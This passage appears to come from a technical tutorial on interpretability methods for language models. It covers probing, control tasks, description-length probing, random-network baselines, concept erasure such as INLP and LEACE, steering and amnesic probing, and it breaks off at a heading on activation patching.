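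| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real part-of-speech tags, but it could also memorize almost any assignment of tags to words. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations were organized by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units greatly reduced memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably reduce memorization.

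Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Earlier papers had taken such gaps in accuracy to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the word to guess its tag.

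Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's chain of reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position could help predict them. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

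Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointing out that the ideal solver of such a task is a lookup table. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, but a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if success came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn the random tags from any representation. Success does seem to depend on the activations too, since the probe must be able to identify each word from them. Selectivity depends on both the probe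 and the activations, so it is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

### Counting the bits

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, she can use it to save most of the bits.

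In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends a first block of labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

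where the sum runs over the later labels and each p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

For example, suppose the message encodes eight labels, each "singular" or "plural". The first two take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on those two gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two, they take 0.32 bits each. If the retrained probe gives 0.95 for each of the last four, they take 0.07 bits each. The message then takes about 2.9 bits in total, which is short because the probe learned the pattern from a few examples. With random labels, the probe could not do better than 0.5 on average, and the message would take at least 8 bits.

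Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't take context into account, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Random tags can be easier to predict from these vectors because a word's random tag never varies, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first layer above the word vectors, the gap was much wider, with 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones.

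A second version of the method counts the probe's weights directly in the total and removes units that add more to the total than they save. It gave similar totals. On the first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. This pruning sets the probe's size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable size by trial and error.

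Description length also gave more stable results than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, comparing accuracies identified the wrong task as the real one in eight cases, while comparing description lengths identified the right one every time. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers reversed, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

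### The objection from information theory

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that activations encode linguistic structure or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference. If probing is meant to find out how much information activations carry about a property, they argued, it should estimate the mutual information between the two:

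I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation R. The difference between them is the mutual information between T and R. A probe's average loss, in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R) in the long run, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, although the usual advice is to use a simple one.

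But the same reasoning threatens the whole enterprise. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle run BERT backwards and recover the sentence S. Processing can never add information about the tag, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

and all three quantities must be equal. This is the result that Lasri and colleagues cite, and it means that a perfect probe would teach researchers about English and nothing about BERT.

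Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT adds to a simple baseline, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech started at 3.61 bits. Their probe reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. On a task that depends more on context, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, its largest advantage was about 12%.

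In the other six languages, BERT's measured advantage on parts of speech was zero or negative. In theory the advantage can't be negative, because activations that identify the sentence also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They thereby concede that actual experiments measure what a particular kind of probe can learn to extract. They conclude that researchers should stop arguing about the size of probes and define "ease of extraction" properly.

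One such definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. In the notation above, with V standing for the set of probes allowed,

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where each H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach, without the activation and then with it. If V contains every possible function, this is just mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information.

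Suppose an input consists of two numbers a and b, each 1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they are equal. The linear probe on (a, b) with the lowest average loss gives every case a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a network adds the product ab as a third entry, a linear probe can read the property perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without the third entry, so the network has only made existing information usable by a linear probe.

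This answers the objection, but it makes the kind of probe part of the finding. Showing that BERT contains information about grammar is no longer a discovery, but showing that a linear probe can read grammar from BERT's activations and not from the raw sentence can be.

*Conditional probing* (2021) compares activations with the input by training one probe on the baseline and the activation together and another on the baseline alone, then reporting the difference. The difference shows what a layer adds to the word vectors, even if the layer has lost some of what they contained. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argues that randomizing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to replacing the activations with a control, as Pimentel and colleagues do, as long as the control is random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still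 describes a "decade-long debate" over what probing performance reveals about a model.

A text-only baseline can be more informative than any of this theory. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes in four model families to detect unsafe requests. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 AUROC on held-out prompts from the same collection, where the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. On prompts written by other people, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier fell to 0.64. The activations did hold some information beyond the words, but for one family the probe's margin over the text classifier shrank from at least 0.15 to 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

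### Labels that travel with something else

A probe trained on unsafe requests may have learned to detect ones that sound alarming. The same study found that its probes, at their default threshold, would block about a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous. No control task would reveal this error, because the probe does read real information from the activations, but the researcher has mislabeled it.

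*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes trained to predict language learners' proficiency from language models' activations on texts the learners had written. On held-out texts from the same collections used in training, the probes beat a baseline by an average of 0.141 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. On new collections, the advantage fell to 0.043. The researchers attribute the drop to the probes relying on languages and topics that happened to go with high or low scores in the training data.

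Researchers can check whether a probe has learned a correlated feature instead of the intended label by testing it on new data where the two don't occur together. For example, they can use formal lies to test a probe that may have confused honesty with formality. But they have to guess which correlated features matter, and passing such a test rules out only the ones they thought of.

### Probing an untrained network

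*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe, trained on activations from a BERT model with random weights, did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative. The experiment used 300 sentences from the reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. It resembles a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because their analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

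The random network had learned nothing about films or sentiment. But even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average of a sentence's vectors still reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that some words tend to appear in bad reviews.

Earlier work had found that probes can be almost as accurate on random networks as on trained ones. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word vectors with random ones, a probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech from the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Description length separated the two networks more clearly, at 192 kilobits for the trained one and 294 for the random one. It was shorter for the trained network on nearly all of their seven tasks. But when the task was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the version that includes the probe's weights was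 slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for the trained network's.

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a formal test. A researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, then randomizes the network B times and trains a new probe on each copy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

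If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test, with 100 randomized copies, to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks. The later layers did show a clear upward trend.
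- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers stayed above the randomized networks, and the effects were much smaller than those against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.
- **Geography in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They already worked on the word vectors, with an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing those vectors through randomized layers lowered R² to about 0.38. By its final layers the trained model was clearly better than the randomized ones, by about 25 standard deviations.

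The drop from 100 to 25 suggests how much a proper baseline can shrink an effect, although the two figures come from different layers. The geography test also kept the model's trained word vectors and randomized only what came after them. It therefore shows that the later layers add something, but not how the vectors came to contain a rough map. Li and colleagues' explanation is that counts of which words appear near each other already contain an approximate linear model of geography. A network trained on text could learn the map from these counts without doing anything sophisticated.

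BERT still has information about sentiment, since a probe can read it from the activations. The test measures only whether training improved on what random mixing of the words provides, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to detect an improvement. Accuracy may also be the wrong score to compare. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words in the trained network. The formula works with any score, so a researcher could use description length instead of accuracy, which seems the better choice given Voita and Titov's results.

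If a probe reads a property more accurately from a trained network's activations than from a randomized network's, training has made that property easier to read. The network may still not use the property. Testing that requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information from the activations and check whether the output changes.

### Linear or non-linear

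Most of these checks favour linear probes. They are harder to overfit than non-linear probes, memorize less, and resemble what the network itself can do, since each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation. Non-linear probes can still be useful because a property may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's MLPs stayed more accurate than their simplest probes even after tuning for selectivity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains, in Xu and colleagues' terms, that activations can hold a lot of information about a property while little of it is linearly usable.

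A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. It is also poor evidence against linear features, because an activation can be a sum of feature directions that a linear probe cannot fully separate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that non-linear decoding can recover more from such a sum than linear decoding can, and Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder had the same gap in practice.

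A linear probe's success is also ambiguous evidence of how the network represents information, a problem that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026) raises in its title. In the circle of days, Monday's first coordinate is 1 and the next highest is 0.62, so a probe that reads only that coordinate and answers "Monday" when it is above 0.8 is always right. Six similar probes would identify the other days. A researcher who saw only the probes' scores might report seven separate day features, even though the network represents the days as one circle.

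Researchers often train both a linear probe and an MLP probe and compare their performance. If the MLP performs much better, this suggests that the activations encode the property non-linearly, provided that a control task or a randomized network rules out the possibility that the MLP computed the property itself.

### A probe for curves

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) still trains on labeled activations but doesn't assume that each concept has one direction. A standard regression probe for release dates fits weights w and a bias b so that w · h + b is close to the year, where h is the activation. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns the targets, by searching for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well.

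In the first stage, it looks for a function f and weights w that keep this quantity low, where zᵢ is the year for example i and hᵢ is the activation:

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ × (roughness of f)

The roughness penalty keeps f from wiggling to fit noise. The method also requires f to have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect and useless solution. Having found the most predictable function, it looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the second stage, it runs the regression in the other direction and finds the vector uₖ by which activations change as each function fₖ changes. Together these give a curve through activation space:

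φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

If the days of the week lay on a circle, the first two functions would be the sine and cosine of the day's angle, up to a rotation, and u₁ and u₂ would span the plane of the circle. A regression on day numbers from 1 to 7 would do badly, because Monday (1) and Sunday (7) are next to each other on the circle but their numbers differ by six.

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2-7b, an openly available language model, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set was used for testing. The model encoded several functions of the release date linearly. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, five of these functions roughly correspond to different decades, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test set. Many of the functions of location correspond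 to individual states.

Modell then used the curve to change the model's activations. For 1,400 works, he added 100 times φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title and recorded the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of z. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year at all. These results are evidence that the curve can influence answers, but they don't establish that the model needs a curve, since moving the activations along a single straight direction might also have shifted the years.

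The Manifold Probe has the same problems as older probes. Its statistical theory assumes that the release year is independent of everything else the activation represents, but release year varies with genre. Hip-hop songs are more recent than swing records on average, so part of what looks like a curve for time could be a curve for genre. The probe also needs a lot of data, tens of thousands of examples for the largest models by Modell's estimate.

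### If features are not directions

A successful linear probe shows that activations carry some information and that the information is in a usable format. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on how different sciences think about representation, distinguishes the two. Neither finding depends on features being directions. A probe that was right about 97.2% of held-out words would keep that accuracy even if features turned out to be curves, or mechanisms in the weights. The comparisons with random tags and randomized networks would also remain valid, because neither involves a theory of features.

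*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. Claims about what a probe can read must be equally specific.

Researchers would have to argue the representation claim again. Calling this probe's weights "the network's plural feature" assumes that there is one direction to find and that training found it.

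In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict release years from Llama's activations and reported that the model represents time linearly. Modell later searched for any function of the year that was easy to read from the activations. At every layer, the best function was almost exactly the year itself, and its R² closely tracked that of a direct linear probe. The earlier measurement held up, but the direction that seemed to be the model's representation of time now looks like one axis of a curve.

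## Removing or adding a probed direction

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property that a probe has found by removing the probe's direction from the activations or adding more of it. If the network relies on that direction, removing it should hurt performance, and adding more should push the output towards the property.

### Removing a direction

If a probe has weights w, removing its direction from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

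h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the direction makes w · h′ zero for every input, so this probe gives every sentence the same answer. A different probe may still succeed, as the four training sentences from the previous section show. For those sentences, the probe with the widest possible gap between plural and singular has weights proportional to (2, −1), which give both plural activations a score of 3 and both singular ones a score of −3.

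| Subject | Activation | Probe's direction removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (2, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.5, 1) |
| plural | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −0.4) | (−0.5, −1) |
| singular | (−1, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, 1) |
| singular | (−2, −1) | (−0.8, −1.6) | (−0.5, −1) |

After the probe's direction is removed, a new probe that predicts "plural" whenever the second entry is above 1 still gets three of the four right. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no probe beats guessing the most common label. Here the second round would turn every activation into (0, 0), erasing grammatical number along with everything else the activations contained.

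*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure) that does less damage. It is based on the theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score on the class's average activation. If these average activations are the same, the probe gives every class the same average score, and variation around that score can only increase its loss.

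LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes the formula comes to

h′ = h − (r · (h − μ) / (r · d)) d

where μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the class averages, and r is d multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which allows for entries that vary together. In the example μ is zero, d is (3, 0), and r is proportional to (2, −1), the same as the probe's weights. So LEACE measures how plural an activation is with the probe's weights but subtracts along the difference between the averages. The last column of the table shows the result: plural and singular sentences now have the same pair of activations, and the second entry is untouched.

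Removing d by ordinary projection also makes the averages equal, though it moves the activations further. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection of this kind blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

The theorem covers only the average loss of linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one class above the other more often than chance when the class averages are equal. A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they might also recover information that LEACE has hidden from a linear probe.

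### Adding a direction

In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector v to the activation with some strength β:

h′ = h + βv

A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations with and without the property. In the example, adding (3, 0) turns the two singular activations into the two plural ones. Moving the singular activations along the probe's weights works less well. Changing their scores from −3 to 3 this way produces (1.4, −0.2) and (0.4, −2.2). The probe classifies both as plural, but neither matches an activation that a plural sentence produced.

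*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to erase a concept is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and their entries are uncorrelated with equal variance. The paper also describes edits that switch a concept instead of erasing it. In the example, subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts would swap the plural and singular activations.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether probe accuracy indicates which properties BERT depends on to predict words. It removed each of six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was left unmasked in the input, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

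Removing a few hundred directions might worsen a network's performance whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each experiment with the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
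| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries give the clearest result. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. By contrast, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4.

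They also gave the removed label back to the network and retrained its final step. If the edit had removed only the intended property, this retraining should have restored accuracy. It did for parts of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with importance to the task, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result because there were only six properties and the size of the edit varied widely. Removing grammatical relations took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. Subtracting the damage from random removal before ranking the properties raises the correlation to about 0.6, which is still not reliably different from zero with six properties. The experiment shows that a property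 can be easy to decode and unnecessary at the same layer, but not that probe accuracy is generally uninformative about use.

The choice of erasure method also changed which layers of BERT appeared to rely most on parts of speech. *LEACE* repeated the experiment one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions but left parts of speech partly decodable, and the damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) likewise proposes replacing INLP in these experiments.

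Because LEACE makes such small edits, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way in the language model LLaMA 7B raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which does not adjust for correlated entries, raised it to 3.24. Using only the older method would have led researchers to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

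### Completeness and selectivity

An edit is informative about a property only if it changes that property fully and leaves others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. (Their selectivity has nothing to do with the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, who used the same word.)

They measure both with validation probes, trained on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. For an edit meant to turn singular into plural,

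completeness = 1 − distance(probe's probabilities after the edit, 100% plural)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9. For an edit meant to remove number, the target is 0.5 each for singular and plural, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit, again scaled so that 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either one is low.

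The test sentences resembled "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". The preprint, which Canby and colleagues first released in 2024, gives these scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
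|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | pushes to the opposite side of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the activation to fool an MLP probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes linear probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, stronger edits changed the subject's number more completely, but beyond some point they also changed the validation probe's output for the other noun. More complete and reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. In the preprint, linear pushes were more reliable in the last three layers and non-linear ones in earlier layers, but the published version concludes that non-linear edits are almost always more reliable. The ranking of methods in the table is therefore less certain than the trade-off between completeness and side effects.

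AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, so the gap between them comes from how they use the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The validation probe was never trained on activations like those that removal produces, so its output on them may be arbitrary. Low completeness is therefore hard to interpret, because the information might still be there or the probe might be unreliable on these activations. A similar concern applies to BERT's later layers, which were also trained only on ordinary activations.

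A high selectivity score, such as 0.72, covers only one other property, and the edit could still disturb hundreds that nobody has written a probe for. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, on a wider range of grammatical constructions.

### Taking apart a truth probe

A probe's direction may affect behaviour even if the parts of it that look most important do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's openly available Gemma-2-9B. When they told the model to answer deceptively, the probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98.

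Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split layer 20's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed 16 features at a time.

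| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation strength together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its reading more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its activation times its alignment, so even a perfectly aligned feature contributes nothing if it is inactive on these statements.

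The paper's title overstates its result. The probe's direction did affect behaviour, since removing all of it changed 18.1% of answers. The attempt to find the influential features from the probe's weights alone failed, but adding information about activations largely fixed this, as the first row of the table shows. The edit did not make the model honest. In one run of 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers only one model and one layer.

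An appendix gives another reason not to assume that a model uses the features a probe weights most heavily. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but when the 30 most important features for the unpenalized probe were compared with the 30 for the most heavily penalized one, only 7% of the features on either list were on both.

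### Chameleon-7B and BAGEL

In November 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probing and removal in models trained on both text and images. They took the difference between a model's average representations of text and of images, scaled it to length 1, and removed it while the model answered questions that contained only text:

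h′ = h − α(h · v)v

α sets how much of the direction to remove, and α = 1 removes it completely. In the navigate task, the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the start. In the control task, it evaluates logical expressions. A large drop in performance on navigate with no drop on the control task would suggest that the model uses the direction for spatial reasoning.

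| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, image-understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe reading only this direction | 100% | 72.9% |
| Extra damage to navigate from removal | 33.2 points | −7.3 points (not significant) |

BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images, each with its own direction. Removing the generation path's direction hurt performance on navigate by 16.8 points more than on logic. The understanding path's direction was readable, at 2.65 standard deviations above random directions, but removing it had no selective effect.

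The probe only had to tell navigate questions from logic questions, which differ in vocabulary, so its accuracy is not evidence of spatial information. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained more probes on navigate questions alone, to predict whether the described route ends ahead of or behind its start. On full activations, these probes were 84.2% accurate for Chameleon and 82.5% for BAGEL's understanding path, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. Accuracy was 90.4% for another model, Emu3, although Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the same navigate questions correctly.

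In Chameleon, removing the "spatial reasoning" direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigate from 42.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points. No random direction had a comparable effect. Navigate is a yes-or-no task, so a model that had lost only its spatial reasoning should still score about 50% by guessing. The much lower score suggests that the edit also disrupted how the model produces answers to these questions. The direction clearly matters for the task, but "spatial reasoning" may be too specific a name for what it represents.

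Removing a direction can also have a large effect even when a probe on it performs poorly, so probe accuracy can be a bad way to choose where to intervene. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the direction at layer 8 told the two kinds of question apart only 54.0% of the time, worse than the average random direction. Removing that direction lowered accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points but did not harm performance on a logic task.

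Adding more of this influential direction at layer 8 changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses the signal about as fully as it can, and that the signal's effect depends on how it varies from word to word, which adding a constant amount does not reproduce. If adding a direction doesn't change a network's behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

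### Steering along a curve

Straight-line edits can move an activation off the curve when a feature lies on one. On the circle of days described earlier, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), close to the empty centre, while the point halfway along the circle is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested both routes in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. With t running from 0 to 1, the two routes from h₀ to h₁ are

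straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two endpoints along the curve. Manifold steering thus interpolates the position (the day, in effect) and then looks up the matching activation.

The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without edits. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.93 on the straight line and 0.34 on the curve. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the deviation on the straight line was on average 2.8 times that on the curve.

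Both routes end at the same activation, so the curve's advantage is in the intermediate points. Those points matter in practice because someone who adds a vector with a guessed strength will often stop partway or overshoot. The comparison also favors the curve because it is constructed to pass through averages of natural activations.

In a more persuasive reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

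Removing a direction can also leave information behind when the representation is curved. If all seven days are equally common, using LEACE to erase whether the day is Monday removes the first coordinate of the circle. The average for Monday then equals the average for the other days, and no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess. But Monday's second coordinate is 0 and every other day's is at least 0.43 from 0, so a small MLP could still identify Monday every time.

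### What the edit changed

The recorded effects of these edits would still hold if the theory of features changed, as would the count of wrong verbs in Hao and Linzen's experiment. Removing a particular vector from layer 5 of Chameleon lowered the model's score on navigate by 27.6 points, whether that vector is a feature, one axis of a curve or a mixture of many neurons' outputs. The results of the control with random directions would also hold, because that control assumes nothing about what any direction means.

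The claim that the edit changed only one feature is much less secure, because removing a direction disturbs overlapping features, as adding one does. In the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, removing the direction of feature 1 from an activation that contains only feature 2 lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. If the network's behaviour changed as a result, that would not show that the network used feature 1.

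Some claims about what information a model uses have needed revision even though the underlying theory stayed the same. Two experiments erased part-of-speech information from BERT, and both assumed that it was encoded linearly. Using a more precise erasure method in the second experiment was enough to change which layer showed the largest effect.

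## Activation patching and causal tracing

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies the output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run into the other. Because this copies the whole output, the researcher doesn't need to know how it encodes information, whereas erasing or adding a direction requires finding that direction first. The copied output is also less artificial than an activation with a direction removed, because the network computed it for a real input.

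### Four runs on one sentence

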